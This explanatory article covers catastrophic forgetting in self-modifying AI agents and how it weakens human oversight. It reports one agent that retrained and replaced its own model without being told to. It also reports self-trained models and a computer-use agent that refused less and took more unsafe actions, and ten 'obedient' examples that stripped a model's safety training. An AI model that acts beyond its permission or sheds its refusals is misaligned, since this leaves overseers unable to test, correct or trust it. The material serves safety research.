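# Catastrophic forgetting in self-modifying AI systems and what it means for human oversight

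## Catastrophic forgetting and systems that change themselves

Catastrophic forgetting is a neural network's sharp loss of earlier learning when it is trained on something new. Psychologists first described it around 1990, in networks that could learn little more than a few sums, and it still limits how developers can update large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A self-modifying AI system is one whose operation makes lasting changes to its own weights, memory, tools, instructions or code. As it changes, it may lose behaviour that people have tested and rely on, such as refusing dangerous requests or asking before it deletes a file.

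### Weights, training and safety behaviour

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights or parameters. To set them, a training program gives the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Repeating this enough times on passages of text, with the next word as the desired output, produces a language model. What the network learns is stored in its weights rather than in a separate list, and any one weight usually contributes to many different outputs.

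Developers seldom release a model in that raw state. They first fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data, partly to make it safer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate the model's answers, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the kinds of answers they preferred more likely. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that this happens in large batches before release, and that telling a chatbot it did a good job does not change its weights.

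Safety behaviour is any behaviour that developers install or require for safety, such as refusing harmful requests, asking for approval or stopping when told. It has no separate, protected place in the network. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) points out that refusals are stored in the same weights as everything else the model learned, so further training can change them too.

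### The first experiments

In 1989 McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve adding one, until it answered all of them correctly. They then trained it on the 17 sums that involve adding two, testing it on both sets after each round. After a single round, the network had forgotten how to add one, whereas a child who learns to add two still remembers how to add one. Its answers to the first set often resembled a wrong number more than the right one. It got worse even at 2 + 1 and 1 + 2, which were in both sets.

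McCloskey and Cohen's second experiment copied a 1959 study of human memory, in which people learned one list of responses to a set of cues and then a different list of responses to the same cues. After the same amount of practice on the second list, people still got about half of the first list right, while the network got almost none. The network easily learned both lists when trained on them together, so the forgetting came from learning one after the other. McCloskey and Cohen tried adding internal units, changing the size of each weight adjustment, practising the first list for longer and freezing some of the connections, but none of these changes reduced the forgetting enough to matter.

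Ratcliff (1990) ran other networks through standard tests of recognition memory and found the same abrupt loss in both small and large networks, sometimes after one exposure to new material. His networks also became worse at telling studied items from unfamiliar ones as they learned more, whereas people become better at it. Researchers call the underlying damage interference, which occurs when new learning changes weights that the old behaviour depends on.

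These results stem from a more general problem, the stability–plasticity dilemma. A learning system must be plastic enough to take in new information and stable enough to keep what it has, and improving one tends to worsen the other. A lookup table is perfectly stable, since adding an entry leaves the others unchanged, but it cannot answer a question that nobody entered. A neural network can generalise to new questions because its knowledge is spread over shared weights, but this sharing also means that learning something new can disturb what it learned before. One way to avoid the dilemma is to stop training altogether, which is roughly what developers do when they release a model.

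### Forgetting as a measured quantity

Researchers can put a number on forgetting by giving the same test of an old task twice:

forgetting = score before the new training − score after it

Suppose a model refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests. Its developer fine-tunes it on programming problems, and it then refuses only 60 of the same requests. Forgetting on this test is 95 − 60 = 35 percentage points. A difference of two or three points on so few requests could be chance, and a negative result would mean that the new training had helped. Suppose the developer also runs ten programming tests, and the score on each rises by 15 points. The average over all eleven tests rises by more than ten points, so anyone who looks only at the average will conclude that the model improved. Developers therefore need to measure forgetting separately for each behaviour that matters.

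The score on the old test measures only what the model does, so a model that fails may still hold much of what it needs to pass. A lower score also does not prove that forgetting caused the drop. In 2025 Betley and colleagues described emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure computer code, begins to behave badly on unrelated subjects. Forgetting, by contrast, is the loss of a good behaviour the model already had. A model that used to decline to write malware and now writes it on request may simply have lost its refusals, but one that starts to recommend crimes to someone who asked about cooking has gained a new bad behaviour. One round of training could cause both changes, and it would be hard to tell them apart with a refusal test alone.

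A system whose goals change, by contrast, may keep every ability it had and use them for something else. Composer, a programming model made by the company Cursor, came close to this. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the model learned to ask users clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalized for code it never wrote. They write that the rate of editing would have dropped steeply without a correction, but the team noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward. Nothing in their account suggests that Composer had lost the ability to edit code.

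### The four parts of an agent

Much of the current work on self-modification concerns agents. An agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop, lets it operate other software and feeds the results back to it. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, divide an agent into four parts that can change. The model is the network with its weights, and the memory is the store of past experience. The tools are the programs that the agent can call. The workflow is the order of steps, often written as code, by which the agent gets its work done. They write the four together as θ = (M, mem, T, W), although in most machine-learning papers θ stands for the weights alone. One step of self-modification is then

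θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

Here θ is the agent before the change and θ′ is the agent after it. The trajectory τ records the situations the agent met and the actions it took during one task. The feedback r may come from outside, such as a passed test, or from the agent's own critique of its work. The function f produces θ′ from θ, τ and r.

For example, when a coding agent repairs a fault, its trajectory lists the files it opened and the commands it ran, and the feedback might be that the tests passed on the third attempt. The function f then changes only mem, adding a note about which command to run first next time. The next task starts from θ′, and repeating the step over many tasks produces a lineage, a sequence of versions each made from the one before. Shao and colleagues describe the designer's task as choosing f to maximize total utility over the tasks, where utility is usually a function of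 performance. If the tasks never call for a refusal, the ability to refuse adds nothing to that total, so the objective gives the designer no reason to choose an f that preserves it.

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, make a coarser distinction, between the weights and a "scaffold" of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. They count only durable changes, which excludes working notes that an agent discards at the end of a task. Changes to the weights tend to be slower, more expensive and harder to undo than changes to the scaffold, and to affect the model's behaviour more generally. Only weights can undergo catastrophic forgetting in the strict sense. An agent can also lose information by deleting a line from its instructions, but anyone with a backup can restore it.

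Existing systems change each of these parts:

- **Memory.** OpenClaw is an open-source framework that, in the description of Shapira and colleagues in *Agents of Chaos*, connects language models to persistent memory, tools, scheduling and messaging. Their test agents could also rewrite their own configuration files, according to The Decoder's *An OpenClaw AI agent asked to delete a confidential email*. The models underneath came ready-made from Anthropic and Moonshot AI.
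- **Tools.** Alita, a framework that Shao and colleagues took as a pattern for their own experiments, lets an agent write new tools during a task and reuse them in later ones.
- **Workflow.** Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* presents a coding agent that reads and modifies its own code. The system scores each new variant on programming tasks and keeps an archive from which later variants descend. VentureBeat reports that Meta researchers have since introduced "hyperagents", which are meant to carry the idea beyond programming.
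- **Model.** Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, had a language model edit its own parameters.

### Who chooses the update

In their November 2026 experiment, Fan and colleagues gave an open 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model its own weights, its graded answers to practice math problems, and a limited number of chances to run itself. They blocked ordinary training, so the model had to work out which weights to change and write the code to change them. It could then compare its edited and unedited versions on the same problems. In the main series of sessions, the surrounding software also checked the finished edit once on reserved problems, and the model then submitted or withdrew the edit.

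The model's best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new problems by 6.6 percentage points, to 63.8%. In five of the first eight sessions, the model withdrew and kept its original weights. Two of the three edits it submitted produced statistically significant gains. Each session started from the original weights, so gains did not accumulate. Success was measured by mathematics answers, so the results provide little evidence about other behaviour. A smaller model in the same family, with 9 billion parameters and without the final check, submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

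Composer's weights also change, and far more often, but its developer, Cursor, decides on the changes. Jackson and colleagues describe a cycle in which Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text or code) from users' sessions, converts the users' reactions into rewards and computes new weights. The company then tests the new version for regressions and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours. Composer's behaviour helps to generate the data, but Cursor's staff designed the reward, start the update and can refuse to release it. A model that selects and submits its own edit does at least part of that work itself.

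The boundary is less firm once an agent has broad access to a computer. TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* describes a laboratory test in which an agent told only to fix an application retrained and replaced the model it was running on.

### What deployed systems change today

In late 2026, most deployed language models still do not change their weights as people use them. Fan and colleagues start from this practice, in which developers train a model once, freeze it and deploy it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative explains that a chatbot that recalls a user's name looks up stored text and places it in the model's input, leaving the weights the same. Users get new weights when the developer releases a new version. In the same January 2026 piece, the Initiative judged that continual learning (a model updating its behaviour from new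 experience without retraining from scratch) had not yet arrived at scale for the most advanced models. It also complained that developers disclose little about how often they update their models, so outsiders have to take some of this on trust.

Cursor's products are the clearest exception. Cursor published its account of Composer in March 2026, according to Daily Dose of Data Science. It had already used the method on Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next action and, by Cursor's count, handles more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor took one and a half to two hours to deploy a new version of Tab and collect the data for the next training step. In both cases, the developer runs the updates. The examples of systems choosing their own weight changes come from research and laboratory tests.

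Changes outside the weights are much more common. Ren and colleagues see self-improving agents moving from research prototypes into deployed systems, and OpenClaw already gives its users an agent with a lasting memory. But Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* observes that a deployed system may accumulate logs and documents and still be no better on day 500 than on day one.

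There is pressure to build AI systems that keep learning after deployment. In a March 2026 paper, summarised in The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don’t learn on their own*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik criticise current systems because people manage all their learning before deployment. Google has built a prototype named Hope, in which some parts update quickly and others slowly. In IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, IBM architect Gabe Goodhart says he thinks Hope may reduce interference but does not solve forgetting. He also gives a commercial reason for keeping weights fixed: "Modern AI relies on static weights to build trust."

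### What oversight consists of

That trust depends on oversight, which is people's ability to know what a system does, correct it, stop it and return it to an earlier version.

Overseers learn how a system behaves largely from tests, and test results apply to the version tested. When a government institute evaluates a model before release, its report holds for users as long as they get the same model. At Composer's fastest pace of updates, a week-long review would cover a version more than thirty updates old by the time it was finished.

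Some parts of a system are easier to correct than others. If an agent retrieves a harmful document, someone can delete the document. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that nobody knows how to remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights as reliably.

Operators can stop a system by cutting off its power or network connection, which needs no cooperation from the model. They can also tell an agent to halt, which works only if the agent obeys. Obeying that instruction is a safety behaviour, so later training can damage it.

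Restoring an earlier version of an agent requires a saved copy of every part that has changed. A developer who saved only the old weights can restore the model, but not the memory, tools and instructions the agent had when it passed the tests.

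## How learning something new damages what was learned before

A model with two weights can show how new training damages old behaviour. It multiplies each of its two inputs by a weight and adds the results, so its output is w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. It starts with w = (1, 0). In task A it should output 1 for the input (1, 0), which it already does. In task B it should output 0 for the input (0.6, 0.8), but it outputs 0.6.

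To correct this, the training program needs a loss, a number that grows as the output gets further from the target. Here the loss is half the squared error. The gradient of the loss gives its slope with respect to each weight. For this model, the gradient equals the error times the input, 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.36, 0.48). The program subtracts the gradient from the weights, in this case at full size:

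w = (1, 0) − (0.36, 0.48) = (0.64, −0.48)

The output on B is now 0.6 × 0.64 − 0.8 × 0.48 = 0, as required, but the output on A has fallen from 1 to 0.64. The program did not use A while learning B. It changed the first weight because B's input uses it, and the output on A depends entirely on that weight. Smaller steps would have done the same damage because they would have reached the same weights, only more slowly.

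The output on A falls by the error on B times the overlap between the two inputs. The overlap is (1, 0)·(0.6, 0.8) = 0.6 and the error is also 0.6, so the output falls by 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If the inputs were at right angles, their overlap would be zero and training on B would not change the output on A. For example, if B's input were (0, 1) with a target of 1, training would move the weights to (1, 1), and the output on A would still be 1.

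The model can do both of the original tasks, since the weights (1, −0.75) give the right answer to each. Training on B alone does not favour these weights over others that solve B. If the program takes a step on A after its step on B, the weights become (1, −0.48) and the error on B is 0.216, down from 0.6 at the start. Further alternation brings the weights arbitrarily close to (1, −0.75). McCloskey and Cohen's network likewise learned both of its lists when it was trained on them together, and developers use the same idea when they mix old examples into new training.

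In a larger network, how much one task interferes with another depends on how they overlap in their use of features, the patterns that the network has learned to detect. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) analysed a simple model of this in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*. In their model, tasks interfere little if they use separate features or use the same features in the same way. The worst forgetting occurs when two tasks share features but use them in opposite ways. This plausibly applies to requests for malware and requests for ordinary programs, which share most of their vocabulary but call for different responses. When the researchers added layers to the model, some forgetting occurred even between tasks with no features in common.

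### Why the damage depends on curvature

The same reasoning works for a network of any size. Let θ now stand for the weights alone, and let Δθ be the change that training on task B makes to them. For a small change, the effect on A's loss is

change in A's loss ≈ g_A·Δθ + ½ ΔθᵀH_AΔθ

g_A is the gradient of A's loss before the change. H_A is the Hessian, a table of numbers that describes how A's loss curves in each direction. The first term is the effect of moving along a slope, and the second is the effect of the slope changing along the way.

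After a network has learned A thoroughly, its weights are near a minimum of A's loss, so g_A is close to zero and the first term nearly vanishes. The damage then comes from the curvature of A's loss. In the two-weight example, g_A is exactly zero and Δθ is (−0.36, −0.48). A's loss has a curvature of 1 along the first weight and 0 along the second, so the damage is ½ × 0.36² = 0.0648. The second weight moved further than the first but did no harm, because A's loss is flat in that direction. If training on A had stopped early, g_A would not be zero, and learning B could either raise or lower A's loss.

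A large network's weights can move in an enormous number of directions, and an old task's loss curves sharply in very few of them. Training on a new task can move the weights disproportionately in these sensitive directions. In the preprint *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained networks on one task and then on another. Nearly 10% of the second update, measured by squared length, lay in the 0.06% of directions most sensitive for the first task. Random changes of the same size caused almost no forgetting.

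Peng and colleagues separate the damage into factors:

damage ≈ ½ × alignment × (size of the update)² × average curvature

Alignment is 1 for an average random update and higher for one that lies more along sensitive directions. In the two-weight example it is 0.72, so learning B did slightly less harm than a random change of that size would on average. In the deep networks, alignment was on the order of a thousand.

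Peng and colleagues' explanation is that training on the first task leaves each layer responding strongly to a few patterns and weakly to everything else. Because inputs pass forward through these layers and error corrections pass back through them, the weight changes that most affect the first task and the gradient from the second task both fall in the same small part of the space of possible changes. The effect is minimal in a network with one layer, appears with the second and grows with depth, so the two-weight example shows only the damage from overlapping data. Peng and colleagues prove their account only for purely linear networks with simplified data.

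The alignment also appeared in ordinary networks, even when the first task was to classify images and the second was to judge the sentiment of a text. If this holds for large language models, a developer cannot assume that fine-tuning will leave refusals intact just because the new examples are unrelated to harmful requests.

### Why reinforcement learning tends to forget less

How a developer teaches the new task also affects how much the model forgets. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce answers from another source, often people or a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, it learns from scores on its own answers. Researchers call data on-policy when the current version of the model generated it.

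In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. They used each method to teach Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open model from Alibaba, to solve mathematics problems, answer science questions or use software tools, and to teach a robot-control model to pick up a can. They trained dozens of models with different settings so they could compare ones that had learned the new task equally well. Then they tested older abilities, such as common-sense reasoning, factual accuracy and programming. Reinforcement learning left these scores almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them, most sharply when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with large losses elsewhere.

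Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a quantity that would predict the forgetting under either method. The best one was the distance between the new model's answers and the original model's answers on the new task, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y|x) log [π₀(y|x) / π(y|x)]

Here π₀(y|x) is the probability that the original model gives answer y to question x, π(y|x) is the same probability for the new model, and the sum runs over all possible answers. The result is zero when the two models' probabilities are the same, and it grows as the new model becomes less likely to give answers that were likely under the original.

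Much of the evidence comes from a small network trained to sort handwritten digits into odd and even and to recognise items of clothing. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so the network could solve the task in many ways. After more training on the digits alone, KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much it forgot about clothing. Measures of weight change explained between 34% and 58%, which fits the earlier point that a large change in a flat direction does no harm. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

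A hypothetical example shows why on-policy training keeps this distance small. Suppose a question has two right answers, P and Q, and the original model gives P 60% of the time, Q 10% and a wrong answer 30%. Reinforcement learning that rewards any right answer removes the wrong one and scales up the others proportionally, to about 86% for P and 14% for Q. Supervised fine-tuning on examples that always answer Q pulls the model towards 100% Q. Both models end up answering correctly every time, but the second has moved much further from the original. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying conditions, this kind of reinforcement learning settles on the fully correct model closest to the original. Their proof swaps the two models in the distance formula, and this version predicted forgetting almost as well in the small network.

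Supervised fine-tuning can also keep a model close to its original behavior if it uses the right examples. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained the small network on the correct labels nearest to its original answers, it forgot even less than it did under reinforcement learning. They also trained the language model only on its own correct answers, with no penalty for wrong ones. This preserved older abilities about as well as full reinforcement learning, so learning from mistakes does not seem to explain the protection.

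Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, repeated the comparison on Qwen models and on Meta's Llama models, with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on precise instructions, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, and measured the average drop on tasks outside the training, including two sets of safety tests. For supervised fine-tuning they used answers from a much larger Llama model. Their results for the larger models, in percentage points, were as follows (a negative drop is an improvement):

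| Model | New task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: drop elsewhere | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
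| Qwen 2.5 7B | Arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Supervised fine-tuning improved both models' instruction following more than reinforcement learning did, so some of its extra forgetting on that task may result from the extra learning. That cannot explain the arithmetic results, where reinforcement learning produced more than twice the improvement with no measurable loss on other tests. The drops are averages over several tests, so they do not show how much refusals alone changed.

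Chen and colleagues also attribute the difference to on-policy data. Having a model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data largely prevented forgetting, but fine-tuning it on correct answers it had written before training began did not. A system that trains on its own recent work may therefore keep more of its old behaviour than one that trains on web pages or other agents' records.

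The evidence that KL divergence explains forgetting is weaker. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between the two, so KL divergence accounts for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. In one comparison, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on its own initial answers had a third of the KL divergence of one trained on a larger model's answers, yet it forgot slightly more.

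Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, found a clearer mismatch in Qwen 2.5 3B. They identified which attention heads (components that pass information between positions in a text) the model relied on to answer chemistry questions. The model kept 68% of these heads after reinforcement learning and 52% after supervised fine-tuning, even though reinforcement learning produced the larger KL divergence. However, they started reinforcement learning from the supervised version, so the experiment does not cleanly separate the two methods.

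Supervised fine-tuning does not always do worse than reinforcement learning. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares two models fine-tuned on answers from a larger Qwen3 model. Google's Gemma 3 forgot across a much broader range of tests than a smaller Qwen3 model did, probably because the smaller Qwen3 model's answers already resembled the larger model's. On one set of hard science questions, the fine-tuned Qwen3 model scored higher than the models trained with reinforcement learning.

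In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting as the new behaviour got further from anything the model already did. Theory can make the method look safer than it is. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that in a simple theoretical model with one old and one new cluster of behaviour, supervised training on the new cluster alone eliminates the old one. Its version of reinforcement learning keeps the old cluster, but it trains towards a target that already includes that cluster, and a real reward may not include it. If an agent scores higher when it skips asking for approval, on-policy training will make skipping more common, even if the rest of the agent's behaviour stays close to what it was.

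### Erased, out of reach or suppressed

When a model stops showing a behaviour, the behaviour may be erased, out of reach or suppressed. It is erased if its basis in the weights is gone. It is out of reach if that basis remains but the usual inputs no longer trigger the behaviour. It is suppressed if the basis remains but something learned later actively blocks the behaviour.

A model that has stopped refusing requests for malware may no longer distinguish malware from other code. Or it may still make that distinction internally, but its later layers no longer turn it into a refusal. A third possibility is that its tendency to refuse is intact, but it has learned a stronger tendency to comply. A refusal test gives the same score in all three cases, but the repairs differ. In the first case, a developer has to teach the erased behaviour again, while the other two may need only a small correction.

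Masip and colleagues offer a way to describe erasure inside a network. They treat each feature as a direction in a layer's activity and calculate how much of that direction the feature has to itself:

C_i = (φ_i·φ_i)² / Σ_j (φ_i·φ_j)²

The vector φ_i gives the direction and strength of feature i, and the sum runs over all the features in the layer, including i. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity C of 1. If a layer has only two features, of equal strength, and they overlap by 0.6, each has a capacity of 1/(1 + 0.36), or about 0.74. New training can turn features towards one another or weaken them, and later layers cannot recover the capacity that a feature loses. If a feature keeps its capacity but changes direction, the layers that read it still use the old direction, though retraining them can in principle fix this.

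To see which kind of damage occurs, Masip and colleagues trained an image classifier on five pairs of image classes, one pair after another. They then rebuilt the final step for each old pair to match the features' new positions. This restored accuracy on the first pair but did little for the others, apparently because their features had faded. The experiment was small, and the researchers call its results preliminary, but they are evidence that some forgetting involves a real loss of learned features.

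Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found a case where most of the early loss was temporary. They taught a small language model facts about two groups of fictional people, A and B, drawing the answers for each group from separate lists. They then trained it on new people whose answers all came from B's list. Recall of the facts about A collapsed, partly returned as the same training continued, and then slowly declined. The model never saw the facts about A again, so those that came back must have survived the collapse.

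The collapse happens because questions about different people look much alike and the new answers all come from one list. Early updates therefore push the model's internal state in the same direction for every question, towards the new answers. This shared push overrides the facts about A, although the differences between them remain. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the push interferes with them, and training partly undoes it. Each update also disturbs the old facts one by one, and that damage accumulates. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shared push, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

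Palit and colleagues also tried a similar correction on OLMo 2 1B, an open language model trained on ordinary text. Removing the single strongest direction from each weight update largely reversed the collapse, whereas removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. Without the correction, the old facts recovered only when the new facts were arbitrary pairings, and never when the model learned the makers of real products, where the product type hints at the maker. Facts can therefore stay out of reach indefinitely while the slower erasure continues. The study tested factual recall in only one pretrained model, and refusals may behave differently.

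### The relearning test

Removing directions from weight updates requires the old weights and a good deal of expertise. A relearning test is simpler. The tester retrains a copy of the model briefly on the lost behaviour and sees whether it returns faster than it would be learned afresh. Hermann Ebbinghaus used the same idea in the 1880s to study his own memory for lists of syllables:

savings = (training needed to learn afresh − training needed to relearn) / training needed to learn afresh

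If a model that never had the behaviour takes 200 training steps to learn it, and a model that lost it takes 20, the savings in training steps are 90%. The tester must check the relearned behaviour on examples left out of the retraining, because the model might otherwise pass by memorising the retraining examples.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, trained a new model on statements about 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it to answer questions about 20,000 more people. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on the first group fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

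The researchers then retrained the model on questions about half of the first group and tested it on the other half. Knowing one invented person's birthday doesn't help to guess another's, so a model that had lost the facts would have scored near zero. The model actually scored nearly 100% when retrained after those 150 steps, and 96% when retrained at the end of the second round. Almost all the facts had survived, but the model had lost the ability to produce them in answer to a question.

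Zheng and colleagues also tested safety behaviour in Llama 2 7B Chat. The model at first resisted every harmful request in a standard set. After they fine-tuned it on ten examples that cast it as an absolutely obedient agent, its safety score fell from 100% to 0%. Retraining it on ten harmful requests paired with refusals brought the score back to about 99%.

This looks like the same result, but it is harder to interpret. Refusals are nearly identical, so ten examples might be enough to teach them to a model that had never had any safety training. Without testing such a model, researchers can't tell how much the original model retained. The test also needs to include harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would score 100% on harmful ones alone. The evidence that earlier learning survived is much stronger for the invented birthdays than for the refusals.

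Even from a clear positive result, a developer cannot tell whether a behaviour was out of reach or suppressed, since both kinds return quickly with retraining. The developer would need to look inside the model, as Palit and colleagues did, or find out whether a differently worded prompt brings the behaviour back without retraining. A negative result is also ambiguous, because the behaviour may be gone, or the tester may have chosen the wrong examples or too small a learning rate.

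Fast relearning shows that a repair will probably take little training, but the model remains unsafe until someone makes it. Between the two rounds of fine-tuning, the Llama model complied with the harmful requests in the test, whether or not its refusals had survived in the weights. Relearning speed can also be measured for behaviour that developers wanted to remove, such as a backdoor, where fast relearning means the behaviour could return with little training.

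## Loss of safety training when a model trains itself

A developer who fine-tunes a model can read the training examples first and add refusals to them, but a model that trains itself produces much of its own training material, usually more than anyone will read. Several research teams have built self-training models that improved at the tasks they practised. When other researchers ran safety tests on some of these models, the models refused fewer harmful requests and took risky actions more often than they had before training themselves.

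### A model that writes its own training data

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, present SEAL, a method in which a model writes the text for its own fine-tuning. They mainly used it to teach Qwen 2.5 7B facts from short passages. One round of SEAL works like this:

1. The model reads a passage and writes a list of statements that follow from it. Zweiger and colleagues call this list a self-edit.
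2. A training program fine-tunes a copy of the model on the self-edit. To keep this cheap, it trains only a small set of added weights.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The program tries five self-edits for each passage and keeps the one that led to the best answers.
5. After 50 passages, the program goes back to the original model and trains it to write self-edits like the 50 best ones.

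The second step is the actual self-modification:

θ′ = SFT(θ, SE)

After two rounds of training, the model's self-edits, which are fine-tuning data it writes for itself, raised its accuracy on questions about new passages from 32.7% to 47.0%. Fine-tuning on the passage alone raised it to 33.5%, and self-edits written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, raised it to 46.3%. People still supplied the passages, the questions and the scoring rule. In a separate experiment with visual puzzles, a small Llama model also chose its own learning rate and number of training passes.

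The reward in this process depends only on how well the model answers questions about the new passage. A self-edit that taught the passage well but damaged everything else would earn the same reward as one that did no damage. Zweiger and colleagues therefore ran a second test, in which the model received eight passages in turn and updated its weights after each one. After each update, they retested it on every passage it had seen so far. Scores on the earlier passages gradually declined as the edits accumulated, though they did not collapse. The standard errors were mostly around three percentage points, so a drop after any single update could be chance, and the evidence for forgetting is the overall decline.

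The model trained on its own writing, which often reduces forgetting. But it wrote each self-edit with the passage in its context, so the text contained facts that it could not have produced from its weights alone. This may be why training on its own writing did not fully prevent forgetting.

SEAL shows that a model can forget as a result of updates it wrote itself. The test measured only recall of the passages, so it is not evidence that the model lost safety behaviour.

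### Refusals after self-training

Shao and colleagues tested safety directly by comparing models that other teams had already put through self-training with the versions they started from. Four of the models came from Absolute Zero, a method in which one model acts as both proposer and solver. It earns rewards for writing programming problems it can learn from and for solving them correctly. A Python interpreter checks the work, and the method needs no outside training data.

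The table gives the results before and after self-training. The first three columns show the percentage of answers to harmful requests that an automated judge rated safe. The last shows the percentage of malware requests that the model clearly refused.

| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | Malware refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B Base | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | – |
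| Qwen 2.5 14B Base | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | – |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Coder | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B Coder | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

Safety scores fell by about 3 to 12 points on the first three tests and by much more on the malware test. The smaller Coder model refused 50 of the 160 malware requests before the training and only one after it. Over the same training, its score on a standard set of mathematics problems rose from 54.0% to 72.6%.

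Shao and colleagues ran Absolute Zero themselves on the two 7B models for 200 steps and repeated HarmBench every 10 steps to see when the loss happened. Safety trended downward throughout the run, whereas it collapsed suddenly in one of their memory experiments. They conclude that the damage accumulates with each step, but their evidence is a smoothed curve, which supports a general decline and can't show that every step did harm. HarmBench has 400 requests, so chance alone could move a score by a couple of points between checks.

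Shao and colleagues also looked at what the 7B Coder model had trained on and found ordinary programming problems and nothing explicitly harmful. They then trained the starting model on the correct solutions from the whole process, using supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. Its HarmBench score fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, compared with 63.5% after reinforcement learning. This fits the earlier finding that reinforcement learning tends to cause less forgetting. But it is only one comparison, and Shao and colleagues do not report whether the two versions learned programming equally well.

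Another model was trained with AgentGen, a method that generates simulated environments and planning tasks within them, then trains an agent on the results. The model started as Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which its developer had already safety-trained. Its safety score also fell on a set of 2,000 test cases for agents, although the detailed tables don't include this model.

### What the base models had to lose

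AgentGen's starting point matters because the Absolute Zero models started from base versions, which their developer had not yet fine-tuned to be helpful and safe. These models therefore had little deliberate safety training to lose. Both Coder models still initially refused almost a third of the malware requests. They may have learned to refuse from examples in their training text.

The other three tests are harder to interpret for base models. A judge may rate an answer as safe because the model refused, or because the answer was too confused to help anyone. A base model is likely to give many confused answers. If self-training teaches it to answer properly, its safety score can fall even though it had not been refusing harmful requests before.

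Another problem with HEx-PHI is that the judge scored each answer from 1 to 5, and Shao and colleagues counted only a 5 as unsafe. A 4 means that the answer contains explicitly prohibited content but does not fully do what the user wanted. If a model simply became better at completing tasks, its answers would move from 4 to 5 and be newly counted as unsafe.

The malware test avoids this problem because it counts only clear refusals, not broken or irrelevant code. The fall from 50 refusals to one is therefore the best evidence in this group that a model lost an earlier behavior. But that behavior was left over from pretraining and may be weaker than refusals that a developer has deliberately trained and tested.

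### A computer-use agent that stopped refusing

SEAgent operates a computer by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. During its self-training, a second component sets tasks that get harder as the agent improves. The training raised the agent's success rate from 11.8% to 35.3% on tasks in a media player and from 4.3% to 22.7% on tasks in a presentation program.

Shao and colleagues gave the old and new versions 140 risky tasks from a benchmark called RiOSWorld. They report how often each version completed an unsafe action:

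| Type of task | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 40.0 | 70.0 |
| Web | 54.5 | 68.2 |
| Multimedia | 60.0 | 91.7 |
| Office | 45.5 | 54.5 |
| Code | 68.2 | 77.3 |
| Social media | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Phishing email | 55.6 | 72.7 |
| reCAPTCHA | 44.4 | 12.5 |
| Account | 8.3 | 14.3 |
| Phishing website | 18.2 | 71.4 |
| All tasks | 39.5 | 55.3 |

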